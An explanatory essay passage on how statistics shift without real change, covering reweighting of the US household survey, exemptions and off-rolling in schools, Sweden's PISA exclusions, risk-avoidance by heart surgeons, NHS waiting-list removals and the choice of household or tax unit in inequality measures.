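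In *Divergent Paths*, Bayer and Charles (2018) compared the earnings of all men, including those without work. The earnings gap between the median Black man and the median white man narrowed from 1940 to the mid-1970s, then widened until it was as large as in 1950. Black men higher up the distribution made substantial gains. Using medians avoids much of the guesswork about the wages of men without earnings, because they go at the bottom of the list and the median does not depend on exactly how little they might have earned.

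Excluding prisoners is reasonable when measuring how easily people who are free to work can find a job, but misleading when measuring how Black men as a group are doing. The exclusion was in use before the prison boom, and there is no evidence that statisticians adopted it to hide a racial gap. The narrower gap in the figures is a side effect of imprisonment.

### How missing immigrants became native-born workers

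In the United States in 2025, the problem came from non-response and reweighting. The Census Bureau conducts the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It projects the population by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, then adjusts respondents' weights each month to match these fixed totals, called *population controls*. There is no control for whether people were born in the United States (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026*, 2026).

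Suppose the controls require a total of 1,000 people in one group, and 80 native-born and 20 foreign-born people respond. Each respondent has a weight of 10, so the estimates are 800 and 200. Four of the immigrants then stop responding. The remaining 96 people must still represent 1,000, so their weight rises to 10.4 and the estimates become 833 and 167. With a control total of $C$, and $r_N$ native-born and $r_F$ foreign-born respondents, the estimated native-born population is

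$$\hat N = C\,\frac{r_N}{r_N + r_F}$$

which rises whenever $r_F$ falls. If 60 per cent of native-born people work, estimated native-born employment goes up from 480 to 500, although nobody has found a job. The employment rate stays at 60 per cent.

If the four immigrants are still in the country, the reported fall in the foreign-born population is false. If they have left, the fall is real and larger than the survey shows, because the correct figure is 160, not 167. The reported increase in the native-born population is false in both cases.

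The St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025) gives the numbers of respondents and the population estimates for people aged 16 and over. FactCheck.org's *Trump's Native-Born Job-Creation Claim Based on Questionable Figures* (2025) gives the employment figures.

| Change, January to November 2025 | Native-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | −6.2% | −5.6% (naturalised), −16.6% (others) |
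| Estimated population | +3.80 million | −1.86 million |
| Estimated employment | +2.7 million | −0.97 million |

The number of native-born respondents fell while the estimated native-born population rose by 3.8 million. The controls had fixed total growth at 1.94 million, so the native-born estimate had to rise by that amount plus 1.86 million to offset the missing immigrants. Even a crude calculation that weights every respondent equally gives a native-born increase of 3.4 million and a foreign-born decrease of 1.5 million from these counts.

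The actual number of native-born adults could not plausibly have risen that much, because it depends mainly on past births and on deaths, which change slowly. The Congressional Budget Office had projected growth of about 1 million.

President Trump and his officials nevertheless used the employment figures to claim that all net new jobs since he took office had gone to Americans. The separate survey of employers showed only 499,000 new jobs between January and November. The native-born unemployment rate was 4.3 per cent in both months. Rates are a better guide than levels here because they depend much less on the estimated size of each group. The Economic Policy Institute's *Don’t be fooled—U.S.-born workers are facing a worse labor market in 2025* shows that the employment rate of US-born people aged 25 to 54 fell from 81.2 per cent in July 2024 to 80.8 per cent in July 2025.

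Comparisons with 2024 contain another error. The Census Bureau had underestimated the population, so when it updated the population controls in January 2025, it added 1.2 million native-born workers at once. That update accounts for more than half of the 2 million increase in native-born employment between July 2024 and July 2025, as Washington Monthly (2025) points out.

### Whether the immigrants had left

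Camarota and Zeigler (2025) argue in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey* that most or all of the fall in the foreign-born population was real. They work for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. They note that the fall persisted for months and that overall response rates didn't drop suddenly. In August 2025 the response rate jumped, but the number of immigrants in the survey did not. Respondents were no less willing to say where they were born. The survey's population controls also assumed high immigration, which should have pushed the estimates up.

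The last argument is sound and matches the example above, but the evidence on response rates is weaker. Non-citizens were 7 per cent of respondents in January, so if one in ten of them had stopped answering, the overall response rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point. People who refuse the whole survey also don't add to the count of unanswered birthplace questions. The St. Louis Fed found that the extra losses among non-citizens were much larger in households new to the survey, which suggests reluctance to take part. Camarota and Zeigler had found no such pattern among first-time households up to August, although they looked at immigrants as a whole.

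As a cross-check, the St. Louis Fed estimated migration from the number of jobs. The employer survey showed 499,000 new jobs, or about 512,000 in CPS terms. If the native-born population grew by 1 million and 59 per cent of those people worked, they would fill 590,000 jobs, 78,000 more than the economy added. Dividing that shortfall by the foreign-born employment rate of 63.5 per cent gives a net loss of 123,000 immigrants. With a lower Federal Reserve estimate of job growth, the loss is 627,000. Both figures are far below 1.86 million, but they assume steady employment rates, and payroll data miss people who work off the books.

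Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Crackdown Fails to Deliver Jobs for US-Born Workers* (2026) reports estimates from the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution that more migrants may have left the United States than arrived in 2025, for the first time in at least half a century.

### What the 2026 reweighting changed

A government shutdown delayed the new controls, so the first figures for January 2026 still used the old ones. That month, the estimated foreign-born population aged 16 and over rose by 830,000. The National Foundation for American Policy (2026) calculated that US-born employment fell by 1.2 million and immigrant employment rose by 0.6 million. Anyone who attributed the 2025 surge to the government's policies would have to attribute this reversal to them too.

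The new controls, which arrived in March, assumed much less immigration. *What to Make of Foreign-Born Numbers in the January 2026 Employment Data?* (Camarota, 2026) gives the Census Bureau's estimate of annual net migration as 1.3 million, down from 2.79 million in the old controls. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics applied the new controls to December 2025, the adult population fell by 231,000, while employment fell by 1.4 million. Updated census data had reduced the number of men aged 25 to 54 and increased the number of women aged 65 and over, who are far less likely to work. The revision lowered the employment rate by half a percentage point without anyone losing a job, and the unemployment rate stayed at 4.1 per cent.

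Camarota (2026) reports in *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought* that, with the new weights, the foreign-born population aged 16 and over was 1.1 million lower in February 2026 than in January 2025. This supports the view that the population fell, but by less than the 2025 data had suggested. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two months use different controls and the survey still misses immigrants who avoid it. Camarota also cites the St. Louis Fed for a gain of 590,000 native-born jobs, but the Fed assumed that number in its calculation rather than deriving it.

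The bureau did not revise the official figures for 2025, so the native-born surge is still in the published series. It produced an alternative series with smoother population changes, but not for separate groups such as immigrants (*Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*). By November 2026, the employment levels showed the opposite pattern. Terrell (2026), in *Foreign-born Employment Surges As Native Workers Decline*, interpreted them as job gains going disproportionately to immigrants, but this interpretation relies on the same unreliable levels.

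There is no evidence that statisticians manipulated the 2025 figures. The controls came from estimates made in 2024, and the method was already standard. There is also no evidence that the government increased immigration enforcement to keep immigrants out of the survey. The false surge was a side effect, but officials kept citing it for months after economists publicly explained the error. FactCheck.org asked the White House about the claim and received no response.

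## Exclusion by schools and hospitals under targets

Schools and hospitals with targets can gain by leaving people out of their data, and their own staff often decide who is counted. Suppose a school needs a pass rate of 70 per cent for a better rating and expects 68 of its 100 pupils to pass. It can teach two more pupils to pass, or it can exempt three who would fail, since 68 out of 97 is 70.1 per cent.

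### How researchers detect it

A rise in exemptions after a target starts is weak evidence of gaming, because exemptions may have been rising anyway. Researchers therefore look for two similar groups, only one of which affects the target, and compare how much each has changed. If the exemption rate goes from $T_0$ to $T_1$ in the group that matters for the target and from $C_0$ to $C_1$ in the comparison group, the estimated effect is

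$$(T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

If exemptions rise from 8 to 12 per cent in a school year with tests and from 5 to 6 per cent in a year without them, the estimate is the difference between the two rises, 3 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount.

The design is most convincing when the comparison depends on a detail of the rules that matters for the score but not for the child. For example, getting better at recognising dyslexia would not explain why a school finds more of it in years when its pass rate is just below a threshold.

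### Disability labels in Florida

Florida introduced a new state test in the 1996–97 school year and used the results to identify weak schools. Pupils with most kinds of disability did not count towards their school's results. *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) uses 4.3 million yearly records of pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties between 1991 and 1999. It compares each pupil's status before and after the test began, so lasting differences between pupils could not affect the result.

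The researchers' simplest estimate is that testing raised the share of pupils with an exempting label by 5.6 percentage points, which is very large compared with the average share of 8.9 per cent over the whole period. But the share was already rising before 1996, and the estimates are smaller when the researchers account for this. They use eligibility for free school lunches as a sign of low income.

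| Estimated rise in exempting labels (percentage points) | Better-off pupils | Low-income pupils |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for earlier trends | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| One trend for everyone | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Separate trends for each group | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Separate trends, two counties only | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Even the smaller figures may be too high. The share of all pupils with an exempting label averaged 8.0 per cent in the five years before the test and 9.9 per cent in the three years after, a rise of only about 2 percentage points. Pupils tend to acquire labels as they get older, and they usually move up one grade each year, so the effect of age is hard to separate from that of the new test.

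A simpler comparison in the same paper avoids this problem. Fourth grade was the first grade in which test results had consequences for schools. Once testing began, the share of unlabelled low-income third-graders who had a label a year later rose from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent. Better-off pupils showed no change between those two grades, and neither group showed a significant change between any other elementary grades. The effect is small, but it appears in the grade and group where the incentive was strongest.

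Better diagnosis is the main innocent explanation. A test could reveal learning difficulties that teachers had missed, and these would be more common among weak pupils. But if the results had prompted the diagnoses, labels should have increased between fourth and fifth grade, after the fourth-grade test, and Figlio and Getzler found almost no change then. They also found that weak pupils became more likely to switch from a disability category whose scores counted towards the school's results to one whose scores did not. The data can't rule out that teachers looked harder for difficulties before the test in order to help pupils.

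A label may have been useful for some of the children, but others may have ended up in special classes that did not suit them. US schools also spent on average 1.9 times as much on a pupil in special education as on other pupils.

### Rating thresholds in Texas

In the 1990s Texas gave each school one of four ratings, from low-performing to exemplary. To reach a rating, a school needed a high enough pass rate among all its pupils and, where the groups were large enough, among its white, Hispanic, Black and low-income pupils separately. The ratings excluded pupils who were in special education, took the test in Spanish, had recently arrived in the district, or were absent. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback (2006) used the thresholds to identify the schools with most to gain from exempting pupils.

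Let $R_0$ be the pass rate a school expects, $R_1$ the rate it expects after some extra exemptions, $T$ the threshold and $Z$ the value of the higher rating. With $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ as the standard deviations of the two forecasts and $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the exemptions are worth

$$Z\left[\Phi\left(\frac{R_1-T}{\sigma_1}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{R_0-T}{\sigma_0}\right)\right]$$

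The term in brackets is the increase in the probability of reaching the threshold. For the school that expects 68 per cent and needs 70, three exemptions raise the probability from 16 to 52 per cent if the standard deviation is 2 points. A school that expects 60 or 80 per cent gains almost nothing from them. An administrator who is gaming the rating would therefore exempt more pupils when the school is near a threshold, and would choose them from the group that is keeping the school from a higher rating.

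Cullen and Reback tested the second prediction by comparing groups within the same school in the same year, using 11,026 yearly school records from 1995 to 1998. They predicted each group's pass rate from the previous year's scores, because the actual rate would already reflect any gaming. They found that the rule, which was meant to make schools attend to every group, had encouraged them to exempt pupils from the weakest ones. Exemptions increased by 0.6 points more in groups below the threshold than in other groups. When they also compared each group with itself in other years, the difference was 1.7 points. It was 2.3 points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for Black pupils, with no similar increase for white pupils.

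The other test followed whole schools as the thresholds rose. A school whose incentive had increased was 1.6 percentage points more likely to raise its exemption rate, or 3.4 points more likely when the rating within its reach was the same as the year before. In the latter group, the exemption rate rose by 0.41 points, mostly through special education and absences. This is a small change, since schools left out 25 per cent of their pupils on average. In a school with an 80 per cent pass rate, the pass rate would rise by less than half a point even if every newly exempted pupil would have failed.

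Gaming therefore explains little of the improvement Texas reported. Between 1994 and 1998 the average pass rate in mathematics rose from 41 to 73 per cent among Black pupils and from 71 to 90 per cent among white pupils, while total exemptions fell after 1995. Cullen and Reback call the strategic behaviour moderate, but it could still determine the rating of a school close to a threshold.

Other evidence is mixed. Cullen and Reback cite a study by Hanushek and Raymond that compared states and found no link between strong accountability rules and special education rates, though state averages could easily hide an effect confined to certain schools and groups. Cullen and Reback also cite Jacob, who found that weak pupils in Chicago's struggling schools became more likely to enter special education. Deere and Strayer, whom they cite as well, found that Texas pupils in special education changed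 how often they sat the tests once their scores began to count, which is hard to attribute to better diagnosis because the change coincided with the new rule.

Texas later closed several of these exemptions, and the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required schools throughout the United States to test nearly everyone. Figlio and Getzler pointed out that the act also created a new incentive. It set a separate target for pupils with disabilities, so a school could raise that group's pass rate by adding able pupils with mild dyslexia, a deliberate use of the Will Rogers phenomenon.

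### Suspensions at test time

A school can also keep a pupil out of the test by suspending them. Education Week (2006) reported a study by Figlio of 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools over four years. In each incident the school suspended two pupils, and in 60 per cent of cases one received a longer suspension. Comparing pupils from the same incident removes many differences in how serious the offences were.

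Weaker pupils were suspended for an average of 2.35 days and stronger pupils for 1.91. That gap alone proves little, since the weaker pupil may have had a worse disciplinary record or been more to blame. But it grew substantially during the testing period, and only in grades where the results had consequences for the school. Pupils' records or prejudice against weak pupils would not obviously explain that timing.

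The timing may be more complicated, however. According to Figlio and Getzler, an early version of the study found that weak pupils received fewer and shorter suspensions in the weeks of preparation before the tests. Schools might want these pupils in class for revision and absent for the test, but it would be odd to prepare pupils for a test and then arrange for them to miss it. Schools may have followed different strategies.

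A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that keeping weak pupils away would no longer help, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement rather than overall performance. Figlio had already circulated the study by then, so the reply does not explain the original finding. It is also only partly right. If improvement is measured by the school's average, losing weak pupils still raises it. If it is measured by each pupil's own progress, a school gains by losing the pupils it expects to progress least, who may not have the lowest scores.

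### Pupils who leave English schools before their exams

English pupils take GCSE exams at the end of Year 11, aged about 16, and the government publishes each secondary school's results. A pupil generally counts towards the school where they were on the roll in January of Year 11. For 2026, the Department for Education's *Information and evidence required for removing a pupil* sets the date at 15 January. A school that loses a weak pupil in December therefore has better results than if it lost the same pupil in February. Pushing pupils out for the school's benefit is called *off-rolling*.

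FFT Education Datalab, a research group that works with official school records, traced the 609,000 pupils who were in Year 7 at state mainstream schools in January 2020.

| Position by the end of Year 11 | Pupils |
|---|---|
| Finished at the same school | 518,000 |
| Moved to another mainstream school | 44,000 |
| Left for a known destination outside the mainstream | 22,000 |
| Left, no destination found | 24,000 |

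Disadvantaged pupils were twice as likely as others to change schools or leave the mainstream. At 24 schools, over a quarter fewer pupils finished than started. Some of these schools are near technical colleges that admit pupils at 14, so a large loss does not show that a school pushed anyone out.

Losing pupils can improve a school's figures. In a presentation on pupils who finished in 2014, Education Datalab reported that 63 per cent of those who stayed at the same school achieved five good GCSEs including English and mathematics, compared with 44 per cent of joiners and 25 per cent of leavers. If ten of a school's 100 pupils leave, and both groups match these averages, the school reports a pass rate of 63 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if the leavers were counted. Tes reported earlier work by the same group, which found that including leavers would have lowered some schools' pass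 rates by up to 17 percentage points. The researchers concluded that in a minority of cases schools were "managing out" pupils.

Most schools' results hardly depend on pupils joining or leaving. FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) adjusts for these movements by reweighting Progress 8, a measure of how much progress pupils make relative to others with similar earlier results. This changed the 2023/24 score by no more than 0.1 in 77 per cent of schools. In six schools, where either weak pupils had left or strong ones had joined, it lowered the score by at least 0.5, roughly half a grade per subject.

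It is much harder to establish how many exits are deliberate. In its research for *Unexplained pupil exits*, the Education Policy Institute, a think tank, tried to isolate suspicious cases by removing moves with an apparent family reason. Education Business' *Thousands leave school system for unknown reasons* (2019) reports that 8.1 per cent of pupils due to finish in 2017 had at least one unexplained exit, up from 7.2 per cent for those due to finish in 2014. The institute's later report found that exits were concentrated in certain groups of schools. In the most extreme cases, according to Tes, a single school had lost the equivalent of a whole class.

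"Unexplained" only means that the records give no reason. Educate Magazine's *300,000 children missing from education in England, with vulnerable pupils hit hardest* notes that schools do not have to record why a pupil leaves, and that the institute doesn't know how many exits are due to emigration. The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of children in England may be 'missing' education* reports that exits are especially common in Year 10. A school trying to protect its results would remove pupils then, but exam pressure might also lead families to choose home education at that stage.

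The trend over time also does not show whether published results lead schools to remove pupils. FFT Education Datalab found that the share of pupils lost after January of Year 10 fell between 2006 and 2013 and then rose, although schools had faced published results throughout. More recently the level has been stable. *How many pupils leave schools between Year 7 and Year 11* (FFT Education Datalab, 2024) shows that about 7 per cent of pupils had left state mainstream schools by the spring of Year 11, both for those due to finish in 2019 and for those due to finish in 2023. According to Tes, the head of Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, said in December 2025 that the number of children missing education entirely had risen by a fifth in one year. That count includes children of all school ages and does not show that schools caused the rise.

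The January count date would allow a better test than any of these. If schools remove pupils to improve their results, more weak pupils should leave Year 11 just before the count and fewer just after it, with no such pattern in Year 9. Without that comparison, the evidence supports the claim that some schools off-roll pupils but doesn't give a reliable national total.

### Sweden's missing pupils in PISA 2018

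The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests samples of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the test and lets each country exclude up to 5 per cent of eligible pupils. In 2018 Sweden excluded 11.09 per cent, the highest rate among the 79 participants. Fifteen others also exceeded the limit. Sweden's average reading score was 506, which appeared to confirm a strong recovery from its poor performance in 2012.

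Schools could exclude pupils with certain disabilities, as well as non-native speakers who had limited Swedish and had been taught in it for less than a year. In *A review of the PISA 2018 Technical Standards in regards to exclusion* (2021), the OECD explained that it had accepted the data because a large, temporary inflow of refugees and other immigrants could account for the high exclusion rate. Sweden met the standards for participation, and its national PISA centre had given assurances that it understood the exclusion rules.

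The OECD could not check this directly, because Sweden had interpreted its data protection law as barring it from recording the reasons for exclusion. The exclusions represented 10,163 pupils nationally. The OECD estimated that about 7,500 of them were excluded because of language, if disability was as common a reason as in 2015. From school registers, it estimated that about 5,300 recent immigrants could have qualified for a language exclusion. The OECD called the two numbers similar, although the first is more than 40 per cent higher than the second.

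The estimate of 5,300 is also generous. It treats every foreign-born pupil who arrived after February 2015 as eligible, including any who already spoke good Swedish. This three-year period allows for up to two years in preparatory classes, which the OECD does not count as teaching in Swedish, and one year in ordinary classes. The newspaper Expressen, whose reports started the controversy, had understood the limit as one year in the country, which would give only about 850 eligible pupils in the same registers. The OECD rejected that reading, but the difference shows that the estimate depends heavily on how a year of teaching is defined.

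In a footnote, the OECD calculated that including the extra 2,200 pupils would have lowered Sweden's reading score from 506 to between 499 and 502, depending on how badly they did.

The Swedish National Audit Office examined exclusions and absences in *The 2018 PISA survey* (2021). It interviewed about a tenth of the school coordinators who had organised the test and concluded that many had misunderstood the criteria and excluded too many pupils. This makes deliberate gaming by schools less likely, and a coordinator had little to gain from raising the national average by a tiny amount. The national education agency had more at stake, because the test results would show whether Swedish schools were recovering, but the coordinators could have misunderstood the criteria without any plan by the agency.

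Researchers later linked the PISA sample to registers covering all Swedish pupils born in 2002. Pupils in the sample had school grades 0.28 standard deviations higher than the full population, and their national test results were 0.21 standard deviations higher in Swedish and 0.19 higher in English. These gaps correspond to 20 to 30 points on the PISA reading scale, or about a year of schooling. Leaving recent immigrants out of the registers barely changed the gaps.

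That estimate is several times the OECD's, mainly because it covers more pupils. The OECD added back only the 2,200 pupils whose exclusion it could not explain, while the registers also include pupils whom schools rightly excluded and the 14 per cent of selected pupils who did not take the test. Adding back all 10,163 excluded pupils, using the OECD's own assumptions about their scores, lowers Sweden's average by 17 to 31 points, which agrees well with the registers. So 20 to 30 points is a fair estimate of the gap between the sample and all Swedish 15-year-olds, but it overstates the effect of breaking the rules.

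The effect on the trend is smaller still, because earlier samples also left out weak pupils. Sweden excluded 5.71 per cent in 2015. Exclusions within schools fell from 9.84 per cent in 2018 to 6.26 per cent in 2022, after the inflow slowed, which supports the official explanation. But the OECD reported that performance gaps in reading had widened, and leaving out the weakest pupils makes such gaps look smaller than they are. In the linked data, the variance of grades was 42 per cent lower in the sample than in the population.

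### Surgeons who avoid very ill patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. Both adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but this removes the incentive to refuse high-risk patients only if the adjustment is accurate. A surgeon might have 90 patients with a 2 per cent risk of death and ten with a 20 per cent risk, which the official formula puts at 12 per cent. The formula would predict 3.0 deaths, but an average surgeon could expect 3.8, and so would look 27 per cent worse than average unless he or she refused the ten high-risk patients.

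A survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996) suggested that some surgeons responded in this way. About six in ten surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and a similar share of cardiologists said that surgeons for such patients had become harder to find. These answers may overstate the effect, because many surgeons disliked the published rates and had reason to emphasise their harms.

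*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. The study followed everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because a surgeon can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. Relative to other states, bypass operations went to healthier patients after publication than before, and outcomes for the sicker heart attack patients got worse.

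Part of the change was beneficial, because very ill patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them. If New York surgeons were turning older patients away, one would expect these patients to become more likely to leave the state for bypass surgery, but Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that they did not. They also found that deaths after surgery fell faster in New York than nationally, but this is weaker evidence, since refusing the sickest patients would produce the same result. Dranove and colleagues avoided that problem by following all heart attack patients, so their finding deserves more weight.

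### Removals from NHS waiting lists

The National Health Service in England has a target for the share of patients on its waiting list who have waited less than 18 weeks for planned treatment. Patients leave the list when they are treated or when staff decide that their record should no longer be there. Checking for such records is called *validation*. In 2025 NHS England, which ran the service, paid hospital trusts for validation according to how many patients they removed.

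A waiting list can shrink even when hospitals treat fewer people than join it. If a list starts the month at 1,000, gains 300 patients and loses 280 through treatment and 40 through validation, it ends at 980. The effect on the 18-week figure depends on which patients are removed. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have waited less than 18 weeks, and validation then removes 80 of those who have waited longer. The share under 18 weeks rises from 60 to 65.2 per cent, the same as if surgeons had treated those 80 people.

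There are good reasons for such removals, since patients die, move away, recover or pay for private treatment, and some appear on the list twice. Hospitals also removed records long before the payments began, so a large number of removals is not evidence of gaming. If all 80 people in the example no longer needed treatment, the correct share was 65.2 per cent from the start, and the old figure made the service look worse than it was. It would still be wrong to present the rise as shorter waits. If 40 of the 80 still needed treatment, the correct share would be 62.5 per cent, and the published figure would be 2.7 points too high.

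An auditor could separate the two cases by contacting a random sample of the people removed. The auditor could also test whether the incentive changed behaviour by comparing removals before and after the payments began, and between hospitals close to the target and those far from it. How hospitals decide that someone no longer needs treatment would also matter, because a patient who doesn't answer a text message may have recovered or changed their phone number. If such a patient needs a new referral, their wait restarts from zero, so they are counted as having waited less than 18 weeks.

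## Changing the unit: persons, households, tax units and countries

Grouping the same people into different units can change a figure even when nobody's income changes. Suppose one person lives alone on an income of 30 and a family of four lives on 60, all earned by one adult.

| What the statistician lists | The list | Mean | Average difference per pair | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each household's total income | 30, 60 | 45 | 60/4 = 15 | 15/90 = 0.167 |
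| Each person's share of household income | 30, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 18 | 120/25 = 4.8 | 4.8/36 = 0.133 |
| Household income divided by the square root of household size, for each person | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Each person's own earnings | 30, 60, 0, 0, 0 | 18 | 600/25 = 24 | 24/36 = 0.667 |

Two households make four ordered pairs, and the incomes differ by 30 in two of them, so the differences add up to 60. Five people make 25 ordered pairs. With income per head, the person living alone has 15 more than each of the four family members, so eight pairs differ by 15 and the sum is 120. With own earnings, the two earners differ by 30. One earns 30 more than each of the three people with no earnings, and the other earns 60 more. These differences add up to 30 + 90 + 180 = 300, or 600 when each pair counts in both orders. The last step divides the average difference by twice the mean.

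The first version compares households, which is useful for questions such as how hard a flat charge per household would fall on each one. Income per head shows how evenly money would be spread if the members of every household shared it equally and saved nothing by living together. The square-root version estimates living standards, assuming that four people need twice as much as one. Own earnings show who could support themselves, which matters if the family breaks up, but they make every child look destitute.

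### Equivalence scales and weights

An *equivalence scale* is a rule that adjusts household income for household size so that households can be compared. Many scales have the form

$$\text{adjusted income} = \frac{\text{household income}}{(\text{household size})^{\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that a second person costs nothing, and a value of 1 means that a second person costs as much as the first. The square-root scale uses 0.5.

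With $\theta = 0$, the family of four has an adjusted income of 60, so its members are richer than the person on 30, and the Gini over persons is 0.089. With $\theta = 0.5$, the family's adjusted income is 30, so everyone is equally well off and the Gini is 0. With $\theta = 1$, it is 15, so the family's members are poorer than the single person and the Gini is 0.133. The right $\theta$ depends on how much people save by sharing a kitchen, a heating bill or a car, which can't be determined from incomes alone.

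Adjusted incomes do not add up to the money people have. The two households have 90 between them, but their five adjusted incomes on the square-root scale sum to 150. A rise in average adjusted income can therefore come from people moving in together as well as from higher pay.

The statistician must also decide whether to count each household once or once for every member. Suppose a household of four has an income per head below the poverty line of 20, and a person living alone has an income above it. The poverty rate is 50 per cent if households are counted and 80 per cent if people are counted. When poor households are larger than others, counting households understates the share of people who are poor.

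### Inequality inside households

Every version in the table except the last assumes that household members share equally. Replacing each member's income with the household average has the same effect as transferring income from richer members to poorer ones. By Dalton's principle, this replacement can only lower measured inequality or leave it unchanged.

Ignoring differences within households lowers measured inequality, but few surveys collect the data needed to show by how much. Haddad and Kanbur (1990), in *How Serious Is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality?*, used records of food consumption in the Philippines. They concluded that ignoring these differences could cause errors of 30 per cent or more in measured levels of inequality and poverty. Patterns across socioeconomic groups changed much less, so household data may still show correctly which groups are worst off. They measured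 how well people's calorie needs were met, which may not vary within a family in the same way as spending on clothes or schooling.

A later survey in Senegal recorded consumption in more detail. *Inequality, Poverty, and the Intra-Household Allocation of Consumption in Senegal* (2020) attributes 14 per cent of the country's consumption inequality to differences within households. This is smaller than the Philippine figure, but the studies measured different things in different countries, so the gap is not evidence of a trend.

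In Senegal, allowing for unequal sharing within households hardly changed the overall poverty rate, because an effect on the mean and an effect on inequality offset each other. The researchers still found that the usual method, which assumes equal sharing, misclassified individuals. Such errors can cancel out in the overall rate. With a poverty line of 12, a couple who consume 20 and 8 average 14, so the usual method misses one poor person. Another couple who consume 16 and 4 average 10, so it counts two poor people when there is only one. The poverty rate across both couples is correct, at two in four, but one of the two people classed as poor is not poor.

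Household-based poverty and inequality measures are calculated as if members share income equally, so anyone trying to improve these measures can also overlook who in the household gets the money. A benefit paid to a father improves them by the same amount whether he keeps it for himself or uses it to feed his children.

### Marriage and the American tax unit

Researchers who study the highest incomes often use tax records, because surveys tend to miss the very rich. The natural unit in these records is the *tax unit*, meaning the people who file a return together, or would if they had to file. In the United States, a married couple is usually one tax unit, while an unmarried couple living together is two.

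Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, report that the marriage rate on tax returns fell from 67 to 37 per cent between 1960 and 2019. In the top 1 per cent it fell only from 90 to 85 per cent. This difference can raise the top income share even if no one's income changes.

Suppose a country has 1,000 married couples, 20 with an income of 1,000 each and 980 with an income of 100 each. The top 1 per cent is ten couples, who receive 10,000 of the total 118,000, or 8.5 per cent. Then 500 of the poorer couples divorce, and each partner keeps an income of 50. There are now 1,500 tax units, so the top 1 per cent is 15 couples, who receive 12.7 per cent of all income. Average income per tax unit has fallen by a third, from 118 to 79. Income per adult is still 59, and the richest 1 per cent of adults still receive 8.5 per cent.

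Measured income growth for the middle class also depends on the unit. Burkhauser, Larrimore and Simon found that the median income of American tax units, before taxes and government transfers, grew by only 3.2 per cent between 1979 and 2007. When they gave each person the income of their household, adjusted for its size, and included taxes, transfers and health insurance, median growth was 36.7 per cent. The second figure also uses a broader definition of income, so the change of unit explains only part of the gap. A politician can make the same 28 years look like stagnation or steady progress by choosing which figure to quote and leaving out its definition.

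Auten and Splinter cite an estimate by Larrimore that the uneven decline in marriage explains 23 per cent of the rise in the Gini for household income between 1979 and 2007. They correct top shares in two steps. First, they make each percentile contain an equal number of individuals, including children, which lowers the top 1 per cent's share in 2019 by 2.9 percentage points. Then they rank tax units by income adjusted with the square-root scale, which adds back 1.3 points because some large families leave the top group and smaller units with more income per person replace them. Between 1979 and 2019, the top share of taxable income, as they define it, rises by 8.4 points before these steps and 7.6 points after them, so the choice of unit accounts for about a tenth of the increase.

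### The dispute over top incomes

Auten and Splinter's main opponents, Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, estimate a much larger rise in inequality. In *Measuring Income Inequality*, Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe report both sets of estimates for the top 1 per cent's share of income after taxes and transfers. Between 1960 and 2019, that share rose from 9 to 15 per cent in Piketty, Saez and Zucman's estimates, and from 8 to 9 per cent in Auten and Splinter's.

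The unit of analysis is a small part of this disagreement, because both teams have moved away from counting tax units equally. Piketty and his co-authors count adults aged 20 and over and split a married couple's income equally. This makes little difference to the trend in income reported on tax returns. Between 1979 and 2019, the top share rose from 7.4 to 17.2 per cent when counted their way, and from 8.0 to 17.6 per cent in the older series based on tax units.

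In a comment that shares its title with Auten and Splinter's paper, *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace most of the gap between the two sets of estimates to income that does not appear on individual tax returns. They put the top share of pre-tax income in 2019 at 19.0 per cent, against Auten and Splinter's 13.8. The gap was 1.4 points in 1979, and six kinds of untaxed income account for three quarters of the 3.8-point growth since then. The remaining quarter comes from many other differences, including the choice of unit and how to rank units.

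The largest of the six concerns partnerships, which can write off buildings and equipment faster than these wear out and so pay no tax on part of their profits. This untaxed income was 2.2 per cent of national income in 2019. Piketty and colleagues assign 65 per cent of it to the top 1 per cent, because rich people own most partnerships. Auten and Splinter assign 11 per cent, because they distribute it according to write-offs on individual returns. Piketty and colleagues have the better argument on this item, since only 5 per cent of those write-offs come from partnerships and most of the rest come from sole proprietorships. The item explains 1.1 of the 3.8 points. Piketty and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about other items, such as who benefits from profits that companies retain.

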